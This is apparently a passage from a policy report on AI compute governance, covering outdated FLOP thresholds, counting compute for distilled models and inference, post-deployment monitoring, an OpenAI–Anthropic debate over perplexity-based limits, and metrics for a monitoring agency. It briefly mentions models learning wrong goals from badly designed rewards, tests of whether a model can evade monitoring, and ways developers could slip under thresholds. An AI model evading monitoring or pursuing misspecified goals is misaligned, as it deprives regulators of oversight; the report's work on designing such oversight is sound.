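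Compute monitoring can't deal with small specialised models, and Sastry and colleagues accept that those need other policies. But even if each ability requires less compute over time, the companies with the most compute are likely to reach new general abilities first. Monitoring those companies can give governments time to prepare defences before versions that need less compute become widespread. This argument fails if more compute stops producing more capable models.

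The warning about China applies mainly to export restrictions. Requiring a US company to report a training run doesn't give China a new reason to build chip factories. The critics are also right that the power to approve training runs in advance, or to switch chips off, needs far more justification than a duty to report. Sastry and colleagues would reserve such advance controls for harms so large that no penalty or compensation afterwards would be enough.

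### Why thresholds go out of date

A threshold can become outdated even if nobody tries to evade it, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations each year. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. These included models that advanced the state of the art. If California, New York and Illinois count compute as McCandlish did, most of the models that Anthropic, a leading developer, released in 2026 are below those states' threshold.

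The counting method matters most when one model is trained on another's output. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of training text for the 100-billion-parameter model in the cold-store case. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token.

- Writing the text: 2 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Training the smaller model: 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
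- Total: 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The smaller model is below the EU's threshold if the regulator counts only the model's own training, but well above it if the regulator also counts the text.

Developers can also get better results by using more compute when a model runs, for instance by letting it reason for longer or try many answers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which an ability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in a model that works longer on each answer.

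Training thresholds do not count the computation used to run a model after training. A customer running AI agents on 5,000 H100s for a month could use about 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as the EU's threshold for training a model, assuming the 8-bit rate and 40% utilisation. The customer could also spread the agents over several providers and countries. Each provider's records would show where it routed the requests, but not necessarily which chips answered them. A compressed model running on the customer's own computers would leave no provider records.

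### Monitoring models in use

Ansari's paper examines 20 ways to monitor or control models after training. Fifteen rely on technology that large providers already use commercially, such as usage meters, account checks, rate limits and suspensions. None is adequate against a state that runs models in its own data centres. Ansari assigned the ratings, but a second reviewer checked seven and gave the same rating for five.

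The law would have to treat this information more carefully than training records. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to communications surveillance, because queries can reveal what a person is thinking or planning. A compute agency does not need the contents of queries, because it can ask providers for each very large customer's monthly chip-hours, divided between training and running models, and investigate only unusual totals.

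Ansari draws lessons from three older monitoring systems. Banks and other financial companies check customers and report suspicious transactions in more than 200 jurisdictions, which suggests that providers could handle similar duties. A compute agency would need to adjust its reporting thresholds over time, as financial regulators do, and exchange information across borders, as national authorities do to follow money.

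Medicine regulators keep collecting reports of harm after a drug goes on sale because trials cannot reveal everything that happens in ordinary use. They run the reporting system themselves, so they do not have to depend on the manufacturer. An AI agency could likewise accept reports directly from users and cloud staff. Most reports would be minor or mistaken, so the agency would need a quick way to identify the few serious ones, much like the second check in the false-alarm example.

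In aviation, bodies independent of both the airlines and the regulator investigate accidents. Ansari also recommends aviation's practice of separating incident reports from legal liability, so that people have less reason to hide mistakes. A company would then pay a fine for concealing an honest counting error, but not for one it promptly corrected. If a company avoids a fine by reporting first, an insider entitled to a share of that fine would receive nothing, which is another reason for the fixed payment suggested earlier.

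### Ways to revise a threshold

Governments have four main ways to keep a threshold current.

| Method | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review on a fixed date | Officials cannot simply forget it | They can review the number and leave it alone |
| Power for an agency to change the number | Needs no new law | The agency may not use it |
| Recommendation by an expert panel | Brings in technical knowledge | Many experts have ties to the companies |
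| Replacement by a measure of capability | Closer to the actual risk | Officials can measure it only after training has begun |

Sastry and colleagues recommend a review at least once a year. US law already requires officials to review the list of dangerous germs and toxins under special controls at least every two years. A two-year interval may be too long for AI. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run in two years will use 25 times as much compute as the largest run today.

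The EU has a version of the second method, since the Commission can change its threshold, but Ansari's earlier paper notes that the law contains no formula for doing so. It also cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. This would spare officials from overseeing many less advanced models, but it might also exempt most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Lowering the threshold would cover efficient new models but also many harmless ones, so no single number can both include the advanced models and leave out the harmless ones.

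It would be better to keep a low compute threshold for a short registration form and use capability tests to decide which developers have heavier duties. Compute is still useful for registration because a developer can estimate it before training starts. An expert panel could recommend a new threshold every year, and the agency would have 60 days to adopt it or publish its reasons for refusing. If the agency did neither, the panel's threshold would take effect.

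### The exchange over perplexity

In November and December 2026, two leading AI companies publicly debated a possible measure of AI capability. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not to cross a limit until they have reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

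Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss. For each token in a test text, they take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, then average the results. A lower figure means better predictions. OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 45%.

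The measure's clear advantage over compute is that it captures improvements in training methods as well as larger runs. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee who, writing in a personal capacity, preferred it to compute alone for that reason.

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists several weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki acknowledged. Companies use different test texts, the score does not correspond to any practical task, and nobody knows the lowest possible value. Perplexity also misses abilities that models gain by reasoning at length before answering.

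In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded on 4 December with the company's own loss figures and an offer to work on shared measures. But Kaplan thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. Kaplan's comparison of loss with an index of test scores, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, shows how much this omission matters.

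| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue the wrong goals. Kaplan instead suggests combining capability tests, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors stationed at the companies. Developers would also wait before using a new model to build its successor.

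Kaplan's objection is convincing against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki did not propose one. The two agree that developers need several measures. Neither company has yet put a number in a binding rule, and PYMNTS notes that Pachocki did not set an initial limit or a date.

A monitoring body could use loss as one piece of evidence if it ran the test itself on text that no developer had seen. Measuring loss per character would also correct for differences in how companies divide text into tokens. The body would need access to models before release, since Anthropic's figures included three internal models from August, September and November that the public could not use. According to 机器之心, the November model scored well above Anthropic's best released one.

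### Judging the monitoring body

Legislators and the public need evidence that the body is working. Five indicators provide most of it, but each can mislead.

| Indicator | What to publish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips accounted for | The share confirmed by inspection or electronic check, and the number missing | In the earlier national example, 1% missing meant 10,000 chips |
| Time from alert to decision | The median and the slowest tenth of cases | Staff can close cases quickly without investigating them |
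| Error rates | False alarms, and the share of violations missed | Nobody can count missed violations from real cases alone |
| Red-team results | Attacks tried, attacks detected and time taken to fix each weakness | Easy attacks produce good results |
| Reversals on appeal | Appeals filed, decided and won | Companies may find appeals too expensive |

To estimate how many violations it misses, the body has to let a red team plant some. Suppose the team hides 20 undeclared jobs in cooperating data centres and the inspectors find 15. The measured detection rate is 75%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be between 51% and 91%. Repeating the exercise each year with new methods would narrow the range and show whether the inspectors were improving.

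Small numbers also make the reversal rate on appeal hard to interpret. If the agency decides 18 cases in a year, a single reversal changes the rate by more than five percentage points, so the agency should publish the number of reversals and the reason for each. A high rate suggests weak evidence or unfair procedures, while a rate of zero may mean that the agency's decisions are sound or that it pursues only the easiest cases.

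The agency should not design or grade its own tests, since its staff would know where to look. An outside auditor, such as the US Government Accountability Office, could choose the red team, check a sample of closed alerts and publish the results without technical details that would help people cheat.
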